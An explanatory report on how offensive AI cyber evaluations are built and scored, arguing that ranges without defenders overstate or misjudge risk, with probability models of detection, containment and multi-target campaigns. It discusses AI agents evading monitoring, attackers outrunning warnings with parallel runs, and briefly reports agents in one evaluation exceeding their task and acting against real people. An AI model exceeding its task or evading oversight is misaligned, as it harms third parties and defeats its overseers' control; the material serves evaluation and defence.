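# Detection and blocking in offensive AI evaluations: what tests without defenders can and cannot show

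## What does an offensive AI test measure, and where would a defender come in?

An offensive AI evaluation tests, in a controlled setting, how well an AI system can carry out cyberattacks. AI companies and government institutes run these tests to find out what a new model could do for an attacker, often in the short time before its release. In most tests, nobody monitors the target network, so the attacker can make mistakes, retry and generate suspicious activity for hours without anyone investigating. A real organisation might block the attack, detect it and remove the intruder, or do neither. Much of the difficulty in interpreting these tests comes from not knowing which would happen.

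The system under test is usually an agent. A language model by itself only produces text. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) describes an agent as a language model with tools, memory and an execution environment (a computer on which it can run programs), which let it pursue a task with many steps. In a hacking test, the agent gets a machine with the usual security software, a goal in plain words, and a budget, which evaluators often set in tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). The agent runs a command, reads the output, and picks the next command until it reaches the goal or the budget runs out.

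### Puzzles, ranges and scores

The simplest test is a capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), a kind of self-contained hacking puzzle that people also solve in competitions. The agent connects to a vulnerable server where the designer has hidden a string of characters, the flag, and must exploit a weakness to retrieve it. A program grades the attempt by checking whether the agent's answer matches the flag.

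CTFs are convenient but simpler than real attacks, as Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on his work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models. The typical CTF runs on a handful of small simulated Linux servers, all visible to one another, with few false trails and little of the tedious exploration that an attack on a company requires. Ghanem also said that CTFs with good defensive monitoring are very hard to find, even though an agent's ability to escape notice is "probably the first thing" he would want to check.

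A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines on which an agent can attempt a multi-step attack. Firewalls separate parts of the network, the machines may run different operating systems, and a detail found on one machine may only be useful on another, so the agent has to explore, backtrack and combine weaknesses. AISI's range The Last Ones divides the takeover of a corporate network into 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Many ranges assume a breach, meaning the attacker starts inside the network. Ghanem's reason for this was that attackers have plenty of ways to get in and AISI cared more about what an agent does afterwards. Such tests leave out the organisation's defences against initial entry, whether or not they include defenders.

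Evaluators score these tests in several ways. For CTFs, they usually report the share of attempts that end with the flag. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026), Anthropic's model solved expert-level CTFs 73% of the time. For ranges, evaluators can report the share of runs solved from start to finish or the number of steps completed. These two measures can give different impressions of the same runs. Over ten attempts on The Last Ones, Mythos Preview reached the end three times but completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) reports only a success rate for its ranges, 50% for the best models. Evaluators can also count the hosts, or individual machines, that the agent has taken over. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) has a track on how far an agent can spread from one foothold across a network of many hosts.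 The paper argues that a final success rate alone is not enough, because it hides which parts of the work an agent can and cannot do.

Counting steps has its own weakness, which is that an easy step counts as much as a hard one. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, a scoring scheme from a company that evaluates frontier models, deals with this by having designers rate the difficulty of each step in advance, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 10 and refers to human skill. They rate several abilities separately, among them operational security, which is roughly the ability to stay hidden from defences. If $c_i$ is the rating for ability $i$ and $n$ is the number of abilities, the score for the step is

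$$\ln\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{c_i} - (n-1)\right)$$

The exponentials make the hardest ability count most, and the subtraction cancels the abilities that the step does not need. A step rated 3.0 for writing an exploit and 1.9 for staying hidden scores 3.2, while a step with two ratings of 3.0 scores 3.7. In Irregular's worked example, based on the published methods of a Russian espionage group, one data-collection step scores 0.8. Most of that score comes from the need to stay hidden, which exists only if the test includes a defender to hide from.

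Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort evaluators put into drawing out a model's full ability through tools, prompts, computing budget or human help, and weak elicitation lowers every score. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest puzzles in AISI's suite on every attempt. When AISI lifted the cap, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

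None of the ordinary scores reflect whether an agent set off an alarm. An agent that reaches step 22 without triggering an alert gets the same score, 22, as one that triggers an alert at step 3 and still reaches step 22. AISI pointed out in April that its ranges did not penalize actions that would trigger security alerts, and concluded that it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

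### How defences stop an intrusion

According to Highland Council's *What you can do to combat cyber attacks*, a one-page guide for organisations, most attacks have four stages: survey, delivery, breach and affect. For example, an intruder, human or AI, might want a bakery chain's secret recipe for Christmas cake. In the survey stage, the intruder reads the company's website and learns who does the accounts. In the delivery stage, the intruder sends the accountant a message that seems to come from a flour supplier, and she gives away her password. The breach comes when the intruder logs in as her. Her account doesn't have access to the recipe, but the intruder finds a note on a shared drive with the IT manager's password. In the affect stage, the intruder logs in as the IT manager and copies the recipe.

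Hardening could have prevented this attack. It means removing weaknesses in advance by patching software, configuring it securely and restricting access. If the bakery had required a second proof of identity at login, the intruder could not have logged in with the accountant's password alone. If nobody had left the note on the shared drive, the intruder could not have got beyond the accounts department.

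Blocking means automatically stopping an action as someone attempts it. Many organisations install endpoint protection, software on each machine that blocks or reports suspicious activity. At the bakery, it might prevent the intruder from running a program to copy the recipe folder. The intruder could still try another method.

Detection is recognition, by a person or a system, that an attack is under way. An alert alone is not detection. For example, endpoint software may record that an accountant's login was used to open four hundred folders at two in the morning, but the record may go unread for months. Larger organisations have a security operations centre (SOC), the team that reviews alerts, investigates them and responds. In this example, detection happens when someone in the SOC looks at the alert and realises that somebody other than the accountant is using the login.

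Response is what the defenders do after detecting an attack, such as cutting the accountant's machine off from the network and resetting both passwords. Containment is the point at which the attacker can no longer advance. The bakery keeps its recipe secret if it contains the attack before the attacker sends the recipe out of the network, and an hour's delay can be enough to lose it. Early detection also matters because, according to Highland Council, an attacker with full access is much harder to detect and remove.

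Hardening and blocking remove a route or a move, but a patient attacker can keep searching for one that remains unless a response stops the search. Stopping it seems particularly important against AI agents because they can keep trying for so long. AISI gave agents up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges and found that Mythos Preview was still making progress as it neared the limit. Another try on an unwatched network uses only computing time. If someone is watching, each further try may also give them another chance to notice the attack, so its success becomes a matter of probability.

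### Five levels of defence

Tests differ in how much of this they contain, and sorting them into five levels makes them easier to compare. The ordering is not an industry standard.

1. Vulnerable systems only. The machines have weaknesses, often ones that the designers planted, and nothing interferes with the attacker. Most CTFs belong here. So, broadly, does The Last Ones, which AISI included when it said that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tooling.
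2. Hardened systems. The designers have closed the easy routes and planted no others. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* sets agents against real products, such as mobile devices and databases, that keep the protections they have in ordinary use. Irregular does not tell the models where to look.
3. Automatic blocking. Software in the network can stop individual actions, but nobody follows them up. Zero Energy, the range in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), had strong security controls and no planted route. It also ran endpoint protection, though with no SOC and no human or AI response to incidents, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported.
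4. Monitoring without consequences. Sensors record what the agent sets off and evaluators study the record, while the attack runs on regardless. Ghanem wanted realistic defensive tools in AISI's ranges partly for this purpose, to measure whether an agent triggers them.
5. Response that can stop the attacker. A person or a program inside the simulated network can act on what it sees. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) puts AI defender agents into a range and compares the attacker's results with and without them on the same infrastructure.

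Only tests at the fifth level are defended, meaning that detection can change the outcome for the attacker. Tests at the other four levels are offence-only, however secure the machines are. The levels rank what the defence can do to the attacker, not how hard the test is. An agent could easily find a well-secured network with no defender harder to attack than a poorly secured one with a defender. A higher level also doesn't always include everything below it, since a designer can assign a responder to machines full of vulnerabilities.

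The fourth level is the easiest to misread because an agent that faces no penalty for setting off alerts has no particular reason to avoid them. The same agent might set off fewer if it could lose its access as a result.

### The evaluators' own monitoring

A test can be closely supervised and still contain no defender. Evaluators watch their agents to keep them inside the test, not to make it realistic. In 2026, agents in one of AISI's cyber evaluations went beyond their task and took action against real people, and AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the changes it made before restarting them, including tighter control of internet access and real-time monitoring of runs. The Australian government's guidance *Securing AI testing environments*, from November 2026, uses the term "AI testing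 harness" for the controls, monitoring and other machinery that evaluators use to constrain and observe an agent.

Zero Energy had only this outer layer of monitoring. According to *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, in the Romanian outlet cursdeguvernare.ro, AISI watched the models to keep them within the bounds of the test, while the simulated company had automated defences but no security team. Evaluators can read a log of every command the agent ran, whereas a company's security staff would see only the traces those commands left on its own systems. So if an evaluator halts a run because the agent has strayed, that isn't evidence that a company would have caught it.

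### From capability to risk

Capability is what an agent can do with the budget, tools and starting position the test gives it. Risk is how likely harm is, given who attacks whom and what defences are in place. Siddik reviews the main hacking benchmarks and warns that they do not estimate the real-world risk from autonomous attacks. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI making a similar point about Zero Energy. Outside the test, AI companies monitor their models and fit them with safeguards, and an attacker would still have to gain initial access and then avoid or outpace any security team on duty.

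Many live networks may be less secure than the simulated one, though, according to Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). He said the Zero Energy results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team. But Help Net Security reports that he also called it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

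How much an offence-only test misleads by leaving out the upper levels of defence depends on how well real targets are defended. If most have a competent team that reads its alerts, the test overstates what an attacker could achieve, perhaps enormously. If most have alerts that nobody reads, the test may be accurate, or may even understate the attacker's chances where the test network is better maintained than theirs. Measuring the error requires experiments that run the same attacker with and without a defender, and records of who noticed when agents broke into real organisations.

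## What defences did the main published tests contain?

In most of the well-known tests, setting off an alarm had no consequences for the agent, but the tests differ a good deal in what the agent had to get past. The table places six of them on the five levels. Three are AISI ranges, including Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial machinery. The others are Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, *AgentCyberRange*, and a trial of an agent called ARTEMIS on a university's live network.

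| Test | Date | Defences present | Defences absent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (level 1) | April and May 2026 | Very few | Defenders, defensive tools, any penalty for alerts | Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs; a later version finished 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (level 1) | April and May 2026 | Very few | The same as in The Last Ones | No solution in April; the later Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs |
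| *FrontierCyber* (level 2) | 2026 | The ordinary protections of real products | Anyone responding to the attack | GPT-6 Astra exploited serious weaknesses in a range of targets, but no fully hardened ones |
| Zero Energy (level 3) | December 2026 | Strong security controls, endpoint protection | SOC, incident response, one Windows safeguard, recent patches | GPT-6.2 Astra solved 12 of 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 completed runs, GPT-5.6 Sol none |
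| ARTEMIS trial (level 4) | 2025 | A university's own security tools and staff | Staff acting to stop the agent | ARTEMIS found 9 valid vulnerabilities and came second overall |
| *AgentCyberRange* (level varies by range) | 2026 | In some ranges, decoys, protection on the hosts or a reacting operator | In other ranges, all of these | GPT-5.5 completed 31.7% of the tasks inside networks |

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

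The company network in The Last Ones is small, and AISI later described it as "weakly defended". AISI credits the US security company SpecterOps with designing and building the ranges used in its research on multi-step attacks, in an endorsement printed in SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the second-best model, completing 16 steps on average, six fewer than Mythos Preview. By May, a later version of Mythos Preview had finished six of ten runs, up from three, and GPT-5.5 had finished three, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

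With only ten runs, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six could be luck. The results on Cooling Tower are somewhat better evidence that the later version had improved. This seven-step range ends with an attack on an industrial control system, a computer that runs physical machinery. No model had solved it before the later version of Mythos Preview did so in three of ten runs.

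AISI explained that when Mythos Preview earlier failed on Cooling Tower, the model got stuck in the office-computer part of the range. It had little chance to attack the machinery, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment. A low score on a long attack may reflect only one obstacle near the beginning, and the same would be true if a defender stopped the agent early.

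AISI concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems on its own, once someone had told it to and given it access to the network. Most of those qualifications reflect something that AISI had left out of The Last Ones: a large network, defenders and defensive software, or the need to break in from outside. All of the qualifications still applied after the May results.

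### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, which AISI published on 1 December 2026, was a much harder test. AISI spent five months building it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review the security design. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research.

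Zero Energy divides its accounts and machines among three Active Directory forests, one each for corporate work, management and research. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions on Windows networks, and a forest is a self-contained installation of it. An administrator in one forest does not automatically have power in another, so an intruder who took over the corporate forest would still need a way into research. The company also gives its administrators a dedicated workstation and signs or encrypts its internal traffic.

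An agent starts on a machine with hacking tools. It can reach the network but has no login for it. AISI told the agents to recover the hash, a scrambled form of the password, for the research forest's main administrator account, but gave no hints about how to do so. The NCSC's review of the design found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

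Two OpenAI models solved the range. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours, a fastest time of 5 hours and 18 minutes, and a median cost of $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 11 runs that it completed, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. An unrelated infrastructure fault ended a twelfth run early. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, failed every time. Engadget reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

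A model that succeeds in twelve out of twelve attempts may still fail sometimes. One with a true success rate of 78% would get twelve out of twelve about 5% of the time. But the gap between the two Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be luck.

An error in the range's router gave the models more help than AISI intended. The design required them to take over an outward-facing machine first and then work inwards, but the error let them reach protected internal servers directly from their starting machine, Help Net Security reports. AISI's own review had missed the error, according to Diario TI. Mathur quotes AISI as saying that the models therefore began from "a position of assumed compromise", though still without login credentials. So the results are evidence about what the models can do inside a network, but much weaker evidence about whether they could have got in.

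AISI also had to turn off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that isolates some login secrets so that an intruder who controls the rest of the machine cannot simply read them. Credential Guard relies on virtualisation (running one simulated computer inside another), and it did not work well on the test machines, which were themselves virtual. It protects only some stored passwords, so its absence may have mattered a lot to the models or hardly at all. The machines had no software updates from September or later, so the network was more than two months behind on patches when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November.

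AISI also tested the models without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI builds into the public versions. Those safeguards restrict what a customer can get the model to do, but they do not affect how secure the target is. They might prevent an attacker from getting the public version to attempt the attack at all, but an attacker could avoid them by using an open model of similar ability.

Other conditions probably made the task harder than a real attack. AISI gave the models no internet access, so they could not look anything up or download tools. In an earlier evaluation, AISI had allowed agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. Zero Energy also had no real users to deceive and none of the neglected old systems common in company networks. It lacked the cloud login services that most organisations now rely on, though it is hard to say whether these would have helped or hindered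 the models. AISI treats the results as a minimum, since better tools, a larger budget or a human steering the agent could improve them.

Help Net Security's account of AISI's technical report doesn't include the number of alerts the endpoint protection raised, so a reader can't tell whether the models triggered almost none or one every few minutes. No defenders were watching during the runs, and the median GPT-6 Astra run lasted nearly two days.

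Press coverage has confused the two AISI ranges. Mathur's article describes Zero Energy as a "weakly defended" network with stronger security controls, but AISI used "weakly defended" for The Last Ones, as Infosecurity Magazine reports. The mistake makes the December result look like a repeat of the April one, although the models had gone from exploiting planted weaknesses to finding their own way through a network its designers had tried to secure.

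### Real products, many networks and a live university

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* replaces the simulated company with real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited high-impact vulnerabilities across a range of targets. Irregular therefore says that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, although the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

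In Zero Energy, by contrast, the same model broke through a hardened network in every completed run. The results probably differ because "hardened" means different things in the two tests. A single product can be very secure while a network of many products is not, because an intruder can exploit the way the machines trust one another. Zero Energy was also not fully hardened, given the missing Credential Guard, the old patches and the router. AISI's result therefore does not show that hardening no longer works against these models.

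Irregular also uses a suite of longer attack scenarios called CyScenarioBench and short exercises called Atomic Challenges. GPT-6 Astra solved one scenario that none of OpenAI's earlier models had solved. On the short exercises, it averaged 100% in simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 85%. It scored 52% in evasion, practically the same as GPT-5.6 Sol.

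*AgentCyberRange*, from researchers at Fudan University, has two tracks. The first tests whether an agent can gain a first foothold, using 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. The second tests how far the agent can go from there, using eight company-like networks with 156 internal hosts. The designers limited which machines can reach one another and included services with no weakness, so an agent can't just scan everything and attack whatever responds.

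Some of these networks also have defences, including honeypots and antivirus-style software on the hosts. Honeypots are decoys that legitimate users have no reason to touch, so any contact suggests an intruder. The design also provides for an operator who monitors for suspicious behaviour and reacts to it. Where that reaction can cut off the agent, the range reaches level 5, which none of the AISI ranges in the table do.

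The best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex coding tool, completed 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. When the researchers gave it more concrete hints, such as where the weaknesses were, it completed 33.0% and 46.3%. Much of the difficulty, at least on the web tasks, seems to be finding a way in. Across the systems tested, agents sometimes got past the protection on a host, but also triggered honeypots and left warning signs.

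The 31.7% figure combines networks with and without defences, so it can't show how much the defences hindered the agents. Comparing the two groups wouldn't show this reliably either, because the networks may also differ in layout or in how hard their weaknesses are to exploit. To isolate the effect, evaluators have to test agents on the same network with the defence on and off, as *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* did.

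A test on a live network may also be offence-only. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones, Jasper and colleagues (2025) set ten professional testers and several AI agents to look for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. Their own agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall, behind one of the professionals. The university had security tools and people to run them, but its IT staff knew about the test and approved flagged actions that they would normally have stopped.

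The trial is good evidence of what ARTEMIS can find on real, partly neglected systems, which no simulated range fully reproduces. It doesn't show how long ARTEMIS could have kept working if the staff had treated it as an intruder. Letting every tester continue probably also made the comparison fairer. If the staff had blocked some testers sooner than others, the ranking would have depended partly on who was on duty.

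### Why evaluators left defenders out

The lack of defenders is partly historical. Ghanem explained in February 2025 that AISI began by adapting public CTFs and only later built its own ranges. Public CTFs rarely include defensive monitoring, but this hardly mattered with the models of the time. No model could complete AISI's expert-level CTFs before April 2025, and a year earlier the best models could barely manage beginner exercises. A model that fails on an unmonitored network will generally fail on a monitored one too, so a defender would have added expense without helping evaluators judge which model was better.

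Adding defenders also takes more time and staff. Zero Energy took five months to build even without defenders. To add a realistic security operations centre, AISI would have needed analysts who knew the network and could cover nights, when the agents keep running.

Short access to new models makes it even harder to include human defenders. AISI had at most four days, or 96 hours, for the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra that Diario TI describes. Twelve runs at the median time of 15.4 hours would take about 185 hours one after another, so AISI must have run copies of the range in parallel. A human team would have had to watch more than one identical company under attack at once, day and night, for up to four days.

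Defenders also make runs harder to repeat. Evaluators want every run to start from the same position, and tools such as the one that runs *AgentCyberRange* reset the machines after each attempt, but an analyst remembers earlier attempts. Someone who has watched nine attacks on the same network will probably recognise the tenth sooner, so the last run would be harder than the first. Software is more consistent than people, but commercial endpoint products take actions of their own, and their behaviour can change during a study. With only ten or twelve runs per model, a few lucky detections could change the result as much as a better model would.

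Finally, some defences simply don't work in a simulation, as AISI found with Credential Guard.

These are reasonable grounds for leaving defenders out of a test meant to compare models. Even an unrealistic test can rank models correctly if they all take the same one and it is hard enough for some of them to fail. The grounds are weaker if the aim is to estimate what an attacker could do to a real company.

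### When every strong model succeeds

A test separates models well only if their success rates are not close to 0% or 100%, and the strongest models now succeed too often on undefended ranges to meet that condition. Suppose one model succeeds 97% of the time and another 99%, and each gets ten runs. The chance that both get a perfect score is $0.97^{10} \times 0.99^{10}$, or about two in three, and evaluators would then see no difference between them. Likewise, two models with success rates of 1% and 3% would both score zero about two times in three, so adding a defender would have been useless when models were weak.

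In April, AISI warned that ranges without defences would stop being hard enough to distinguish the most capable models or track trends. Its shorter tasks soon had the same problem. AISI uses them to estimate the longest task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need, and the estimate requires tasks that the model often fails. By May, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 rarely failed even the longest ones, and AISI could not have made a reliable estimate without its cap on tokens, Help Net Security reports.

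An easy test can also hide a large difference between models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol were six percentage points apart in Irregular's simulated network attacks but a hundred points apart on Zero Energy. The two tests measure different things, so the comparison is rough.

Zero Energy separates both Astra models from GPT-5.6 Sol, but it has already reached its limit, because the two Astra models differ only in time and cost, not in success rate. On an unmonitored network, GPT-6 Astra's extra 27 hours only add to the cost. On a monitored one, the model could also be detected during those hours, and the two might no longer be tied.

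*AgentCyberRange* reported a best result of 31.7%, well below the maximum. The system that achieved it ran on GPT-5.5, which is older than the models that solved Zero Energy, so the result may be a poor guide to how the newest models would do.

Evaluators can keep their tests useful for longer by making the networks more secure. According to Mathur, the next version of Zero Energy will have stronger isolation between parts of the network and two starting positions, one outside it and one inside. Both changes should make the results more informative, especially about whether a model can get into the network. But they test hardening, and a model could still pass however many alerts it triggered. In April, AISI said that its future ranges would include active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. By December, it had added endpoint protection, but no one was yet responding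 to what the software detected.

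## How does the chance of being caught change the odds of a successful attack?

Simple probability calculations give a rough idea of how much harder a defender makes an attack. The success rates and run lengths come from AISI's tests, but the detection chances and containment times are only illustrative because nobody was defending the test networks.

### Detection at each step

Suppose an attack has $n$ steps and the defenders have the same chance $d$ of catching and stopping the attacker at each one. The attacker then gets through any single step with probability $1-d$. If the steps are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't affect the chances at another, the probability of finishing uncaught is

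$$(1-d)^n$$

An attacker would finish the 32 steps of The Last Ones uncaught about 52% of the time if $d$ were 2%, 19% of the time if it were 5%, and 3% of the time if it were 10%. So defenders who miss 19 of every 20 steps would still stop most attacks, because the attacker has to avoid detection at all 32 steps.

This assumes an attacker who never fails for any other reason. If $s$ is the success rate without defenders, the overall chance of success is $s(1-d)^n$, provided that the attacker's ability to finish is unrelated to its chance of being detected. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten runs, so $s$ is 0.3. With $d$ at 5%, its chance of success falls to 5.8%. This figure is uncertain because ten runs give only a rough estimate of $s$. If the true success rate without defenders were 7%, the overall chance would be about 1%, and if it were 65%, the overall chance would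 be about 13%.

Some published risk models multiply probabilities in the same way. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes the steps of an attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and assumes that the attacker must succeed at every step. *Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019), a RAND Corporation paper, does the same for layers of defence. If each layer fails with probability $p$, an attacker gets through all $n$ layers with probability $p^n$.

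The most doubtful assumption is that detection at each step is independent. Suppose half of all organisations have a 10% chance of catching an attacker at each step and the other half never read their alerts. The average chance of detection per step is still 5%, but an attacker who picks a target at random finishes uncaught 52% of the time rather than 19%. Nearly all of those successes are against the organisations that never read their alerts.

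*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a preprint from the company Bud Ecosystem, proves a general version of this for repeated attempts to check whether systems are secure. It shows that using an average success rate in the calculation overstates how many checks eventually succeed. The same mathematics applies to repeated attempts to spot an attacker, so using an average detection rate overstates how many attackers the defenders catch.

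Machines on a single network can also share a blind spot. If the same software monitors all of them, an attacker it misses at the first step is more likely to evade it at the second. Lohn represents this with a factor $f$, which makes the chance of completing $n$ steps uncaught $f^{n-1}p^n$, where $p$ is the chance of evading detection at each step if the steps are independent. With 32 steps, a 5% detection chance and an $f$ of just 1.02, the attacker finishes uncaught 36% of the time, nearly double the figure for independent steps.

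Dependence can help the defender too. An analyst may ignore one strange login but look harder after the second or third. *Toward a Theory of Cyber Attacks* (2019) models a defender who becomes more likely to stop the attacker's next move after discovering each one. If the defender learns fast enough, the number of machines an attacker is likely to take over grows only with the logarithm of the time available, so doubling the time adds a fixed number of machines instead of doubling the total.

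Steps also differ in how much work they require. In an earlier study of its 32-step corporate range, AISI reported a run that completed 22 steps, equivalent to about 6 of the 14 hours it then estimated a human expert would need for the whole attack. (AISI later raised that estimate to 20 hours.) The remaining ten steps would therefore take a person longer than those 22, and they might give defenders more to notice.

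An agent may also need several attempts at a step. If each attempt carries a 1% chance of detection and each step takes five attempts, the agent makes 160 attempts and finishes uncaught 20% of the time, about the same as with a 5% chance per step. A less skilled agent is therefore easier to catch than a skilled one on the same route, so ability and detection aren't really separate. If the successful runs are the ones with the fewest mistakes, the 5.8% estimate is too low.

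Detection also helps less when the attacker can reach what they want early in the attack. With $d$ at 5%, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting through the first ten steps. If those steps lead to valuable data, catching the attacker at step 20 is too late to protect it.

### A race against containment

A security team working through a queue of alerts may take hours to reach the one that matters, no matter how many the attacker has set off. The attacker wins if they reach their objective before the team contains the attack. Let $T$ be the length of the attack, measured from the first action defenders could notice, and let $M$ be the average time from that action to containment.

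The simplest assumption is that containment times follow an exponential distribution. This means that as long as the attacker is still at large, the chance of containment in the next hour is always the same. If $M$ is 24 hours, it is about 4% an hour. The attacker's chance of winning is

$$e^{-T/M}$$

The table applies this to three run lengths from Zero Energy: GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run (5.3 hours), its median run (15.4 hours) and GPT-6 Astra's median run (42.6 hours). The containment times are illustrative.

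| Average time to containment | 5.3-hour attack | 15.4-hour attack | 42.6-hour attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 27% | 2% | Under 0.01% |
| 24 hours | 80% | 53% | 17% |
| 7 days | 97% | 91% | 78% |

With an average containment time of 24 hours, the newer model's chance of success is about three times the older one's, 53% against 17%, even though the calculation assumes it is no quieter. A model can become more likely to finish before it is contained without getting better at hiding. GPT-6 Astra, for example, was a much stronger attacker than GPT-5.6 Sol but hardly any better in Irregular's evasion exercises. If defenders cut the average containment time from 24 hours to 4, the chance that a 15.4-hour attack succeeds falls from 53% to 2%.

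Lohn arrived at the same formula in 2019, for attackers who cover their tracks. He wrote the chance of staying undiscovered as $e^{-\lambda \tau n}$, where $\lambda$ is the rate at which defenders discover an attacker, $\tau$ is the time the attacker needs for each defence, and $n$ is the number of defences. Doubling any one of the three has the same effect. So if AI halves the time an attacker needs for each defence, defenders have to double the number of defences, or discover attackers at twice the rate, to be as safe as before.

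Speed helps an attacker less when software reacts to each action within seconds, because an agent that works three times as fast still takes the same actions. A sudden burst of activity may even be more conspicuous. Many networks have both automated defences and a human team. If software has a 2% chance of stopping the attacker at each of 32 steps, and a human team takes 24 hours on average to stop the attacker, a 15.4-hour attack succeeds about 28% of the time, assuming the two defences work independently.

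The exponential assumption unrealistically allows containment in the first few minutes. A team has to detect the attack and then respond to it. Suppose detection takes 16 hours on average and response always takes another 8, which keeps the overall average at 24 hours. The 5.3-hour attack now succeeds every time, because it ends before the team could finish responding, even if detection were instant. The 15.4-hour attack succeeds 63% of the time and the 42.6-hour attack 12%.

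*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* gives a formula for a case in which the length of the attack varies too. Let $\alpha$ be 1 divided by the average length of the attack, $\gamma$ be 1 divided by the average time to detection, and $m$ be the fixed delay between detection and effective response. If attack and detection times are independent and both exponential, the defenders stop the attack with probability

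$$\frac{\gamma}{\alpha+\gamma}\,e^{-\alpha m}$$

In the preprint's example, attacks take 50 seconds on average and detection takes 10. Defenders who respond immediately stop 83% of attacks, but those who need 30 seconds to respond stop only 46%. Even instant detection would raise the second figure to only 55%. The percentages depend only on the ratios between these times, so they would be the same if the times were in hours. A company that buys better detection without speeding up its response may gain little from it. Peter Haigh of the NCSC made a similar point about the Zero Energy results, according to Diario TI, saying that such attacks would be detectable but that detection only helps if defenders react in time.

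*Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data* (2021) models the race between attacker and defender in more detail, using results from MITRE's tests of security products. It represents an attack as a series of states and estimates how long the attacker takes to succeed against different defenders. Against one defender, the attacker succeeded unimpeded about 80% of the time. Another defender had a much better opportunity to detect one attack, at its ninth step, than to detect a second attack, but that alone wasn't enough to reduce the attacker's success.

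All of this assumes that containment is final. In *Time Dependent Analysis with Dynamic Counter Measure Trees* (2015), a study of a malicious insider, detection and mitigation lengthen the attack, but an insider with enough time is sure to reach the goal. In a version of Lohn's model, defenders keep repairing the defences that an attacker breaks. They can hold out if they have more defences than the attacker can break in the time it takes to find and repair one. If finding and repairing a broken defence takes ten hours and breaking one takes an hour, they need more than ten defences. If an AI agent can break one in ten minutes, they need more than sixty.

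### Many targets

A criminal who doesn't care which company pays can try lots of them. If each attempt has a chance $q$ of success and the $N$ attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-q)^N$$

If $q$ is 5.8%, as in the step-by-step calculation, 50 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success and about three victims on average. Twelve attempts give slightly better than even odds of a success. Fifty runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy would come to $8,400, which a criminal gang could probably afford easily. Each company's risk from a single attempt is still 5.8%, and so is the chance of success for a spy who needs one particular company's secrets, unless they can try again.

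By the same arithmetic, Lohn found that the number of layers of defence an organisation needs grows more slowly than the number of attackers it faces. If each layer stops half of the attackers who reach it, a tenfold increase in attackers calls for only three or four extra layers. This assumes that the layers fail independently. Repairing defences faster than attackers break them scales much less well, because the number of defences needed then grows in proportion to the number of attackers.

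Warnings between defenders could greatly reduce the attacker's odds. Suppose the attacker tries the 50 companies one at a time, and the first to detect the attacker immediately warns the others, who can then block the attack completely. If failed attempts expose the attacker for as long as successful ones, about 81% of attempts are detected, 5.8% succeed, and the rest fail unnoticed. Since 86.4% of attempts end in either success or detection, the attacker's chance of succeeding before being detected is 5.8 divided by 86.4, or about 7%, compared with a 95% chance of at least one success without warnings.

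Real warnings are slower and less complete. An attacker can also run copies of an agent against all 50 companies at once. The warnings may then arrive after the attacks have finished, in which case the chance of at least one success goes back up to 95%. If the attacker uses two waves of 25, the first wave has a 78% chance of at least one success.

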